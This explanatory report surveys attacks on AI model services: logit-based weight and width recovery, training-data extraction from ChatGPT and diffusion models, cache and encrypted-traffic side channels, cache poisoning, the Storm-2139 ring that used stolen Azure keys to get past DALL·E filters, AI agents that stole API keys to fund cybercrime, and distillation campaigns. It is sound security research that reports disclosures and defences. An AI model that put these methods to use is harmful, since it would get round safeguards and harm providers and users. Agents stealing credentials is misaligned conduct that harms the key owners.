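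An image service gives a copier the same kind of material, prompts paired with the resulting pictures, and people have assembled large collections of such pairs. None of these studies tested whether an image model trained on such pairs also learns style before substance. If it does, copying would hurt an image provider more than a text provider, because customers of an image service pay largely for how the pictures look.

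### Finding a model's width from its logits

In March 2024, two groups independently showed how to recover the exact weights of one layer of a language model, though exact weights had seemed out of reach for large models. The papers are *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) and *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024). Both attacks use the same linear algebra.

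A language model turns the prompt into a list of d numbers, the hidden state h. The number d is the model's width. The last layer is a matrix W, which has a row for each of the v tokens in the vocabulary and a column for each of the d numbers. Multiplying h by W gives the v logits:

z = Wh = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + h_d w_d

Here w₁ to w_d are the columns of W. Every list of logits the model can produce is a linear combination of these columns, and the prompt affects only the coefficients. LLaMA 7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, so its lists of logits have 32,000 entries but can vary in only 4,096 independent directions.

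Suppose an attacker collects the logits for n prompts and makes each list a column of a matrix Q. Then Q = WH, where the columns of H are the n hidden states. The rank of a matrix is the number of columns that remain after removing every column that is a mixture of the others. A product can't have a higher rank than either of its factors, and W has only d columns, so

rank(Q) ≤ d

The rank equals the width d if W's columns are independent and the prompts are varied enough for H to have rank d. In practice, the prompts are nearly always varied enough once n exceeds d. The attacker therefore adds prompts until the rank stops rising and takes that rank as the width.

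In a toy model with five tokens and a width of two, let the rows of W be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, −1) and (−1, 1). Three prompts might give:

| Prompt | Hidden state (secret) | Logits (visible) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0, 1) |
| 2 | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5, −2) |
| 3 | (5, 0) | (5, 0, 5, 10, −5) |

The attacker tries to build the third list of logits from the first two. To match its first two entries, the attacker must multiply the first list by −1 and the second by 2, then add them. The other three entries then match too, since −3 + 8 = 5, 0 + 10 = 10 and −1 − 4 = −5. Unrelated lists of five numbers would almost never fit like this. Any further prompt gives another mixture of the first two lists, so the rank stays at two, which is the width. The attacker then needs only two logits for a new prompt to calculate the other three.

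Real logits contain rounding errors, so no list is an exact mixture of others. The attacker instead calculates the singular values of Q, which measure how much the lists vary in each independent direction, and looks for the point where they drop sharply to near zero. Carlini and colleagues tested this on six models with public weights and came within one of the true width for five of them. For the smallest version of GPT-2 they got 757 instead of 768, and found that the model uses only 757 of its 768 directions.

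The same calculation recovers W up to multiplication by an unknown invertible d × d matrix G. The attacker can't tell W from WG, because a model with last layer WG and hidden states G⁻¹h produces identical logits. ReLU networks have the same kind of ambiguity.

### Getting the logits out of an API

No commercial API that either group knew of returned a full list of logits. But OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens, and its logit bias setting let customers add a number to the logits of up to 300 tokens, for example to keep the model from using certain words. Together, these features were enough for the attack.

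The attacker picks four unlikely tokens and adds a large bias B to each, which lifts them into the top five alongside the token that would normally have come first. The API then reports log-probabilities y for all five. Subtracting two log-probabilities cancels the constant they share, so for each lifted token i

zᵢ − z_top = yᵢ − y_top − B

Suppose an attacker adds a bias of 20 to one token's logit, and the API reports log probabilities of −0.1 for that token and −12.1 for the token that is normally most likely. The biased token is 12 higher, so its real logit is 8 below the other's. Repeating this for all 100,000 tokens of a vocabulary takes 25,000 queries per prompt. To find only the model's width, d, an attacker needs the logits of slightly more than d tokens for slightly more than d prompts.

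OpenAI gave Carlini's group permission to attack five of its models and confirmed that every width they found was correct.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

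The group recovered the last layer only from ada and babbage, and then deleted the data. It did not try to recover the last layer of the other three models, and it withheld the widths of the two gpt-3.5-turbo models at OpenAI's request.

Finlayson and colleagues published an estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo's width. They collected nearly 6,000 lists of outputs for less than $1,000 and found that the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and 4,650th. Errors in collecting the data can only raise that number, and widths are usually powers of two, so they guessed that the true width was 4,096. Known models of that width have about 7 billion weights, so they thought gpt-3.5-turbo probably used about as many for each token. This is fairly speculative. OpenAI didn't always choose a power of two, since babbage-002's width is 1,536.

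### How much this gives away

The last layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 7B it has 32,000 × 4,096, or about 131 million weights, less than 2 percent of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the earlier layers, because they are not linear, and knew of no immediate practical use for the layer they had recovered. The width is a clue to the model's size, which OpenAI and Google had kept secret. But a rival can't use the width to build a better model, and distillation is still a better way to get a working copy.

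The shortcut from the toy model may be more useful to someone copying a model. Once the directions in which gpt-3.5-turbo's logits can vary have been mapped, getting the full list of probabilities for a new prompt takes about 800 queries instead of 25,000, and the map can be shared. A student model learns more from full lists of probabilities than from the text alone. The lists can also help reconstruct a hidden prompt, the private instructions that a business puts in front of its users' messages.

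Finlayson and colleagues thought that customers gained more from the leak than providers lost. The set of possible directions works as a signature of the model, and it differs even between neighbouring checkpoints from one training run. If a service's logits change but the signature doesn't, the provider has probably edited a hidden prompt or fine-tuned only part of the model. If the signature also changes, the provider has changed the last layer or replaced the whole model. A customer could use this to detect an unannounced update, or to catch a company selling somebody else's open model as its own. This is useful, but it depends on features that providers had reason to restrict once the attack was public.

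### What the providers changed

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after Carlini's group warned them. OpenAI had made a related change in 2023, when it stopped customers from combining log-probabilities with a setting that repeats the prompt. It did so because the combination gave log-probabilities for every token of the prompt.

Removing logit bias stops the known attacks, but it also removes a feature that developers use to control a model's wording. Letting developers block specific tokens instead would keep some of that control without helping an attacker. A provider could also offer logit bias and log-probabilities but never both in the same request, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. The attack would still be possible, because an attacker can raise a token's bias until the model outputs that token, and the bias needed shows how far its logit was below that of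 the most likely token. The best version of this attack took 3.7 queries per logit. A provider can also add meaningless extra dimensions to the last layer, so that a model of width 768 appears to have a width of 1,024.

In June 2025, OpenAI's API still offered logit bias and the log-probability of the most likely token, according to *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025), which uses such outputs to recover hidden prompts. Finding one token's log-probability by repeatedly halving the range of possible biases takes about 17 queries for a range of 100 and a precision of 0.001. In July 2026, *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) reported that major providers had removed or restricted logit bias in response to the attacks of 2024. It presents a method that doesn't need logit bias and claims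 to recover a model's depth (its number of layers) and total number of weights as well as its width. It also describes Incompressible Knowledge Probes, obscure factual questions whose answers a model can't work out and must have memorised, which could still be asked however tightly a provider restricted log-probabilities.

Work on recovering the weights has advanced more slowly. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) builds on a refinement that Carlini's group described. Many models rescale their hidden states to lie on a sphere, so the logits lie on a stretched sphere, and fitting its shape narrows the unknown matrix G to a rotation or reflection. The paper also begins to look one layer deeper. If that layer passes its information through a bottleneck, the shape of the collected data can reveal the bottleneck's width, but not the layer's weights.

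None of this has a direct counterpart for a diffusion model behind an API. The attack needs numbers that come straight out of one matrix multiplication, and the pixels of a finished picture do not, so the rank of a large collection of pictures would reveal little about the width of any layer. Image generators that build a picture piece by piece, as the one in GPT-4o did, might be an exception. If such a model uses a final matrix to score the candidates for each piece, an API that returned those scores could expose the matrix in the same way. The provider can avoid this by returning only the picture, and few customers would have a use for the scores anyway.

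### Recovering training pictures

An image service can leak its training data, however, because the model outputs a memorised picture as ordinary pixels. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) showed this with Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen. They assumed that the attacker knows the captions of some training images, can send them as prompts and sees only the generated images.

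An image model normally produces different pictures from the same prompt, so if many attempts give almost the same picture, the model has probably memorised it. The researchers generated 500 images for each caption and looked for groups of at least ten in which every picture closely matched every other. Plain backgrounds can make different pictures seem to match, so the researchers divided each picture into 16 tiles and judged each pair by the tiles that differed most.

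"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" tested Stable Diffusion with the captions of the 350,000 images that had the most near-copies in the training data. Among the 175 million pictures generated, 109 were near-copies of training images, and more than half of these were photographs of a recognisable person. Most of the recovered images had appeared at least 100 times in the training data, although the search favoured duplicates by design. The count is conservative because it excludes pictures that show a recognisable person without reproducing a particular photograph. Stable Diffusion can draw such pictures of Barack Obama, for example, and the person shown may object to them just as much as to a copied photograph.

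Imagen reproduced 23 of the 1,000 training images with the most duplicates. The researchers considered this rate much higher than Stable Diffusion's, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the 350,000 captions used for Stable Diffusion included many with far fewer duplicates. A second test, on each model's most unusual training images, is more convincing. Imagen reproduced three of 500, each of which appeared only once in its training data, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000. Imagen was the larger model and had trained for longer on fewer images.

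The researchers also trained their own models on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 tiny photographs. About a million generated pictures contained copies of 1,280 training images. After they deleted 5,275 near-duplicates and retrained, the number fell only to 986. They expected deduplication to help more with large collections, where copying was more strongly tied to duplicates. OpenAI's earlier success with deduplication for DALL·E 2 supports this.

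The attack is expensive to run on a paid service. At the price of the DALL·E 2 beta, about three cents a picture, the Stable Diffusion experiment would have cost more than $5 million. The 500,000 pictures from Imagen would have cost about $16,000, or $700 for each training image recovered. But someone who knows the caption of a particular photograph can find out whether a model has memorised it by generating 500 pictures, for about $16. A photographer could use this test to look for her own work.

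### Making ChatGPT repeat itself

Text was much easier to recover. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, counted a passage as recovered if at least 50 consecutive tokens exactly matched their reference data. They first prompted nine fully open models with short excerpts from Wikipedia and generated a billion tokens from each. Between 0.1 and 1.5 percent of the output was memorised text. An earlier study had confirmed only 600 memorised passages from GPT-2, mainly because people had to check each one by hand with a web search.

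ChatGPT, then running on gpt-3.5-turbo, seemed much safer. Only 0.02 percent of its output on similar prompts was memorised, probably because OpenAI had trained it to answer as an assistant instead of continuing a text. The researchers then disrupted this training by asking ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. It did so a few hundred times, then began to write other text, some of it copied from the training data. The share of memorised text rose about 150-fold, to roughly 3 percent. The trick worked only with single-token words, and some worked far better than others, with "company" producing 164 times as much training data as "know".

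The researchers spent $200 on queries and recovered more than 10,000 different passages from ChatGPT, the longest over 4,000 characters. The passages included paragraphs from novels, whole poems, program code and a person's email signature with contact details. The researchers also checked 15,000 outputs for personal information, and 16.9 percent contained some that ChatGPT had memorised.

OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so Nasr and colleagues compared ChatGPT's output with nine terabytes of text from the web. When they searched Google by hand for passages from 494 outputs, they found 150 online, while the automatic comparison had found only 70. Their cautious statistical estimate was that ChatGPT had memorised at least 1.5 million sequences of 50 tokens. By analogy with an open model, they thought the real number was probably in the hundreds of millions, or about a gigabyte of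 text. This larger figure is an extrapolation from a small sample of ChatGPT's output, and nobody outside OpenAI could check it.

The researchers discovered the flaw on 11 July 2023, reported it to OpenAI on 30 August and waited 90 days before publishing. It did not work on any other commercial model they tested. The trick is therefore obsolete, but it showed that ordinary tests of a chat model can greatly underestimate how much it has memorised. A provider that had measured only the 0.02 percent would have thought its training had solved the problem.

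### From passages to whole books

Later studies recovered much longer texts. Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization*, gave Llama 3 70B, one of Meta's downloadable models, the first 500 tokens of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and had it continue in steps until it reproduced nearly the whole book. Popular books were easier to recover than obscure ones, probably because the training data contained more copies of them. Duplication therefore appears to be an important cause, as it was with the memorised pictures. They also found that fine-tuning only a tiny fraction of the weights could undo the protections in a version of the model trained to follow instructions.

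*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found up to ten times as much memorisation of some books in Llama 3 and later models as its researchers had expected in the worst case. Larger models generally memorise more, and *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) confirmed this for three sizes of Llama 2. It also found that counting only exact copies is misleading. For example, one passage had zero chance of being copied exactly but an 86 percent chance of being reproduced with at most five small edits, which a filter that blocks only exact matches would have let through.

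All three studies used models with public weights. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested four commercial models and recovered two entire books still under copyright, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*, almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers gave each model the opening of a book and, if it continued correctly, kept asking for more. In most cases they got at least part of the first chapter before the model departed from the real text. The requests for more text typically cost less than a dollar per book with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and more with some of the others. The researchers warn against ranking the four models, because they tested only certain books under certain conditions. But their results show that filters and training against copying had not removed the risk from commercial services by the time of the tests.

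Follow-up work on image models has looked more at those with public weights. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) attributes the copying to the lists of numbers that represent the prompt. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) recovers training pictures from the fine-tuned models people share online, which are often trained on a handful of images of one person or one artist's work. That attack needs the weights. If a provider keeps them private, an attacker has to use the 2023 method, which takes hundreds of pictures per caption but needs only captions and finished pictures.

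## 2023 to 2026: caches, encrypted traffic, fine-tuning and stolen keys

The attacks of 2023 and 2024 used the content of a model's answers. An outsider can also learn from how quickly an answer arrives or how many bytes it takes up, which usually exposes another customer's secrets. Filters don't prevent these leaks because they examine only content.

### Answers that start too soon

A language model has to process every token of a prompt before it can write the first word of its answer. For each token it computes intermediate results, which in nearly all chat models depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts begin with the same 4,000 tokens, the results for those tokens are the same. A provider can store them after the first prompt and reuse them for the second, which is called prompt caching. This saves a lot of computing when a business puts the same long instructions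 before every question, and it doesn't change the model's answers.

Caching changes how soon the answer starts. Suppose a provider keeps one cache for all its customers, and someone with a copy of a confidential contract wants to know whether anyone else has asked the model about it. She sends the first ten pages and measures how long the reply takes to start. If it starts unusually fast, another customer has probably sent the same pages recently.

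Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 API providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024 (*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, 2025). They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters up to 25 times from one account. Then, from another account, they sent a prompt with the same first 4,750 letters and a different ending, and measured the response delay. They compared 250 of these delays with 250 delays for entirely new prompts. They counted a difference as caching only if one that large would occur by chance less than once in 100 million tests. The most thorough version of the test cost between $1.69 and $8.44 on the chat services.

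Researchers detected caching at eight providers. Seven shared a cache among all customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the shared cache belonged to an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. OpenAI's and Anthropic's chat models shared a cache only within a customer's own organisation, as both companies had documented.

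The test also revealed part of the design of OpenAI's embedding model. A cache can serve prompts with different endings only if the model computes the results for each token without using later tokens. OpenAI's model therefore had to work this way, which the company had not disclosed.

Someone using this attack must already know the text or guess it. Gu and colleagues tried to work out unknown prompts one token at a time and failed. They couldn't reliably detect a single extra cached token, and they couldn't repeat the measurement because testing a guess puts it into the cache. Cache hits also became hard to recognise when prompts were much shorter than about 1,000 tokens.

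The simple fix, at least for text, is to give every customer a separate cache, so that no customer can detect another's prompts. The provider keeps most of the savings from caching, because different customers rarely send long prompts with the same beginning. After Gu and colleagues warned them, at least five providers made changes, and some stopped sharing caches between organisations. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper came out.

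### Reusing half-finished pictures

Some designs for image services store partly denoised pictures and reuse them for later requests, a technique called approximate caching. Storing only the results of processing the prompt would save little computation, because prompts are short and most of the work goes into removing noise. When a new prompt arrives, the service uses CLIP to turn it into a list of numbers and compares this with the lists for earlier prompts. If one is similar enough, the service continues denoising the picture stored from that earlier request, now using the new prompt. A request for a fox in a snowy forest might start from another user's wolf in a snowy forest. In NIRVANA, a design from Adobe, a new request can skip up to half of the denoising steps.

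Sun, Jie and Liu (2025), in *Attacks on Approximate Caches in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, built their own copy of NIRVANA and attacked it from more than 600 kilometres away. They could detect a cache hit even when it skipped only a tenth of the denoising steps, because the picture arrived 0.92 seconds sooner with FLUX and 0.48 seconds sooner with Stable Diffusion 3, the two downloadable models they tried.

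Pictures generated from the same half-finished image also tend to share a layout, because a diffusion model settles the layout early. The researchers sent about 14,000 probing prompts, used delay and layout to work out which ones had hit the same cached entry, and reconstructed the original prompt from each group. The reconstructed prompts had an average similarity of 0.78 to the real ones, where 1 means identical. The attack recovers a prompt's subject and style more than its exact words, but the attacker needs no prior knowledge of the prompt and never sees the victim's picture. Gu and colleagues' attack on a text cache could only confirm a prompt the attacker already had.

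An attacker can also use the cache to alter other users' pictures. Sun and colleagues rewrote 50 stolen prompts to include a company logo or simple symbol, repeated this for six logos, and sent the rewritten prompts to the service so that it would store the results. They then replayed a million prompts from real users. With FLUX, 3,646 of these started from a poisoned entry, and 2,104 of the resulting pictures visibly contained a logo that the user had not asked for. That is about 0.2 percent of the replayed prompts, from only 300 poisoned ones. Ordinary prompt caching for text doesn't allow this, because reusing the cached beginning of a prompt doesn't change the answer.

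The remedies for text work poorly for images. A text provider can hide a cache hit by delaying the answer, but an image service that did so would still reveal the layout. Separate caches for each customer would stop the leak but probably eliminate most of the savings, since the design depends on different customers asking for similar pictures. Sun and colleagues suggest choosing at random among several similar entries, filtering out logos, and slowing down accounts that send many probing prompts. They tested only their own system, so their results don't show that any commercial service leaks this way. A provider that shares such a cache should tell its customers, as Gu and colleagues recommend for text.

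### Reading the outline of an encrypted answer

Both cache attacks come from another customer of the service, but an internet provider, a government or whoever runs a café's Wi-Fi can learn something without an account by watching a user's connection. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, hides a message's content but not its length, because encryption adds only a constant amount to it. This reveals little about a long document sent all at once, but language models usually stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. The packet sizes therefore roughly follow the lengths of the words, and the pauses show how fast the model generated the text.

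In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) investigated whether the sizes and timing of encrypted packets are enough to identify the topic of a conversation. They wrote 100 wordings of a question about whether money laundering is legal and put each to 28 language models up to 100 times, mixed with more than 11,000 unrelated questions. Using only the packet sizes and timing, they trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering conversations and tested them on wordings left out of the training data.

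For 17 of the models, McDonald and Bar Or projected that an eavesdropper could pick out a fifth of the money-laundering conversations without any false alarms, even with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the topic. This projection is fragile. Other percentages in the results imply that each test included only about 2,300 unrelated conversations, and a single false alarm among them would have lowered the projected precision, the share of flagged conversations that are really about the topic, from 100 percent to less than 5. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading. But their classifiers improved with more data, and an eavesdropper who watches the same person for months doesn't have to rely on one conversation.

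They tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, which they chose partly because it resisted them. The scores combine the eavesdropper's precision with the share of target conversations found, and 100 is a perfect score for the eavesdropper.

| Defence | What the provider does | Score without | Score with | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | adds meaningless text of random length to each piece | 97.5 | 92.9 | some extra data |
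| Batching | sends five tokens at a time | 98.2 | 94.8 | text appears in bursts |
| Packet injection | mixes in fake packets | 98.1 | 93.3 | two to three times the traffic |

Batching worked much better for most of the other models they tried. They also judged that random padding probably made the attack impractical for now, although 92.9 is still a high score. They began warning providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some providers declined to act or never replied.

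An eavesdropper can learn much less from an image service that delivers only the finished picture than from one that streams text. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) explains that the Azure version of DALL·E, for example, returns a link from which the customer downloads the picture. An eavesdropper sees roughly one file size and one delay, compared with hundreds of each for a long streamed answer. The file size hardly identifies the subject, although a compressed picture of fog takes up fewer bytes than one of a crowded market.

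The size could still help somebody who already has the picture. If a dissident generates a cartoon of a president and posts the file unchanged, the police could search recorded traffic for a download of exactly that size. An eavesdropper can also tell when the service refuses a request, because an error message is far shorter than a picture. These are inferences from how TLS works, and nobody seems to have tested them on an image service. Padding every file to one of a few standard sizes would largely prevent this kind of matching, and customers would barely notice because they wait for the whole picture anyway. A service that shows previews while it draws, or sends a streamed text reply with the picture, loses part of this advantage.

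### Checking what customers train

Some providers let customers fine-tune a served model on their own examples, which can weaken the model's safeguards. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) describes the usual defences as filtering the training data, testing the tuned model and moderating its use.

On Azure, Microsoft automatically screens the training data a customer submits. If the screen finds harmful content above a set severity, the training job fails and the customer gets a message naming the categories, such as violence or self-harm. Microsoft doesn't charge for the failed job, which is fair to an honest customer with a few bad examples in a large file but also lets a prober find out for free what the screen accepts. After training, Microsoft tests the new model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. A model can behave well in these tests and badly afterwards,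 so the provider still has to monitor it in use.

These checks also produce false alarms, which can block a finished model. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that a model trained to turn questions about data into analysis plans had failed OpenAI's safety tests. The customer then reran an earlier job, whose model had passed, with the same data and settings, and the new model failed too. According to a reply in the thread, OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this, and rejected jobs might need another day or two. Customers can't see these tests, so they can't tell whether the data or the test is at fault.

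OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists only language models from the GPT-4.1 family as available for this training, and OpenAI is moving its fine-tuning guides into legacy documentation, according to *Model optimization*. Customers who want an image model to draw a particular product or face can instead upload reference pictures, or they can fine-tune a downloadable model such as Stable Diffusion without any provider checking what they do.

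A provider that did offer fine-tuning for images would need a different kind of check. A text screen looks for harmful examples, but the few photographs needed to teach a model a person's face can be harmless. No classifier can determine from the photographs whether the person agreed, and testing the tuned model on standard prompts wouldn't show this either. The provider would have to ask for proof of consent or limit what any tuned model may draw.

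### Storm-2139

Every check on a customer assumes that the customer is sending the requests. In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that a group was using API keys stolen from its customers to make prohibited pictures with DALL·E on Azure. Microsoft's Steven Masada, in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, said that the group had exploited customer credentials exposed on public websites. Programmers sometimes publish code without removing the key. In the amended complaint, however, Microsoft says it doesn't know how the group obtained all the keys.

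Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. According to the complaint, its members built a simple application for making pictures and a proxy server that sent users' requests to Azure with the stolen keys, which made the requests seem to come from paying companies. The application also tried to stop the service from rewriting prompts and reported when a filter had rejected one, which helped the group learn how to get around the safeguards. The software could also remove the data that marked a picture as AI-generated. Microsoft says the defendants made thousands of harmful images, including non-consensual intimate pictures of celebrities.

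In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia, and the court let it seize a website that the group depended on. Two months later Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted them and supplied access, often at several price levels, and users who made the pictures. Microsoft had also identified two people in the United States, whom it didn't name because criminal proceedings might follow, and it was preparing referrals to American and foreign police. All of this is Microsoft's account, written in support of its lawsuit.

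Customers of Azure's OpenAI service had to give accurate names, locations and contact details and meet Microsoft's eligibility criteria. By default, Microsoft also stored prompts and pictures for up to 30 days to look for abuse. The thieves got in anyway by using the keys of companies that had already passed the checks. An identity check establishes who opened an account, but anyone with a copy of the key can use the account. Suspending the account also works badly, because it cuts off the company that owns the key while the thieves switch to another one.

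Microsoft advises customers with live applications to use its identity service, Entra ID, or to replace their keys regularly and monitor who has access to them. But keys were the default for most Azure services, and busy programmers tend to use the default. Stronger sign-in for employees doesn't solve the problem, because most requests to an API come from programs. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* describes a later attack in which an intruder used the identities of two automated programs to delete most of the targeted storage accounts. The secret for one of those identities had appeared in a public post on GitHub, though Microsoft couldn't confirm that the intruder got in that way.

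Thefts of keys have since grown in scale. In March 2026, criminals compromised LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to many providers' models, and collected credentials from more than 2,500 organisations, including keys to AI services. The Ukrainian outlet 24tv.ua reported in *Понад 2500 жертв і терабайти таємниць* (2026) that some of the stolen credentials still worked nearly five months later. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports an Amazon investigation of a campaign that ran from 3 October to 5 November 2026. AI agents searched the internet for exposed applications, took their keys, tested them and pooled the working ones to pay for the model requests they needed to find more.

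The owner of a stolen key is more likely to notice some uses than others. Running agents around the clock or copying a language model (which companies have also done through fraudulent accounts) takes enough requests to raise the bill noticeably. But at DALL·E 2's old price of just over three cents a picture, 5,000 pictures would cost the owner about $160, which a large company could easily miss. To catch that kind of theft, the provider has to notice a change in what the customer requests, such as a switch from product photographs to nude images of celebrities.

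## 2025 and 2026: language models are distilled at scale

American providers accused companies of distilling their language models in 2025 and 2026. These companies mainly used accounts that they or their resellers had opened, not stolen API keys. The providers' terms forbid customers from distilling the models to build competing ones.

### The accusations

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1, a language model that writes a long reasoning trace before it answers. DeepSeek's app soon became the most popular free iPhone app. The company had said that training V3, the model underneath R1, cost only $5.6 million. OpenAI then said it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distilling OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek was one of the companies it investigated, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

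In September 2025 Anthropic barred all companies under majority Chinese ownership from its Claude models, wherever they were based. It expected this to cost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI* reports that within hours of the ban Zhipu, a Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, offered Claude's customers a kit for switching to its own model. The ban affects how to read the later accusations, because any account a Chinese-owned firm then used broke the rules, whether the firm was copying Claude or using it for routine programming.

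On 12 February 2026, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and were systematically harvesting its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) described more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed them to three Chinese laboratories.

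| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | Evidence that Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grades for answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision, later the reasoning traces | metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
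| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and tool use by agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) | metadata, infrastructure, timing that fitted its public product plans |

DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax move almost half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

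The American government took up the complaint on 23 April. In a White House memo, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote of "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", as quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*. He claimed that the campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

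Anthropic next accused Alibaba, the Chinese technology group that makes the Qwen models, of distillation. It first attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba, made through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). By September it attributed to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges made between May and July, and said it had disrupted distillation by seven laboratories based in China (ThePrint). The two Alibaba counts cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added.

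Also in September, the American security agencies NSA and CISA published a joint advisory with the FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, say that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, and call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. In one case, MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and tried to trick it into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

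Some dates in the advisory don't match the models' release dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have had later versions of R1 and V3 in mind, but both American models still came out after the period they give. Their list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI releases publicly. These errors don't disprove the campaigns, but they are a reason not to treat the list as an exact record of which models were used to train which.

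### What a reasoning trace teaches

Suppose someone asks a model how long two pipes take to fill a tank together if one alone takes six hours and the other three. The answer is two hours. A student model trained only on the answer could learn to divide six by three, which would be wrong for almost any other pair of pipes. The reasoning trace rules out this shortcut by showing that the pipes fill a sixth and a third of the tank per hour, which adds up to half a tank per hour, so a full tank takes two hours.

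A trace also gives the student model much more to learn from than an answer alone. The student trains by predicting the teacher's text one token at a time, so a five-token answer provides five training targets and a 2,000-token trace provides 2,000. Many of those tokens come from steps where the teacher decides what to try next or corrects a mistake.

The advantage of training on traces grows with the length of the problem. If a student gets each step right 80 percent of the time, it completes a ten-step problem in about 11 percent of attempts (0.8¹⁰) and a thirty-step problem about once in 800. A developer could use reinforcement learning, letting the student practise by itself and rewarding it for right final answers, but it would hardly ever get a reward on the long problems. If training on traces raises the success rate per step to 95 percent, the student completes 60 percent of the ten-step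 problems and 21 percent of the thirty-step ones, which is often enough for it to improve through practice. Real steps aren't independent or equally hard, so these percentages only illustrate the effect.

In its report on R1, DeepSeek demonstrated something similar with its own models. It trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples from R1, most with the reasoning written out. The student solved 72.6 percent of the problems from a mathematics competition, while the same Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning without a teacher solved 47 percent. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the reasoning traces from that of the final answers, but it shows that a good teacher can save a lot of work. It also helps explain why these campaigns could transfer more than style, which was most of what Gudibande and colleagues' students had learned from ChatGPT in 2023.

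Anthropic calls the transcripts of Claude's reasoning "the most valuable kind of data" for distillers, in a post quoted by The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. But a rival can also make good use of short answers, even when the reasoning is hidden. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a written list of criteria. With such grading, a student model can write ten solutions to a problem, the teacher can score each one, and the developer can train the student to write more like the best. Other operators collected tens of thousands of tasks for their students to practise on, which hiding the reasoning also does not prevent.

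### Getting at hidden reasoning

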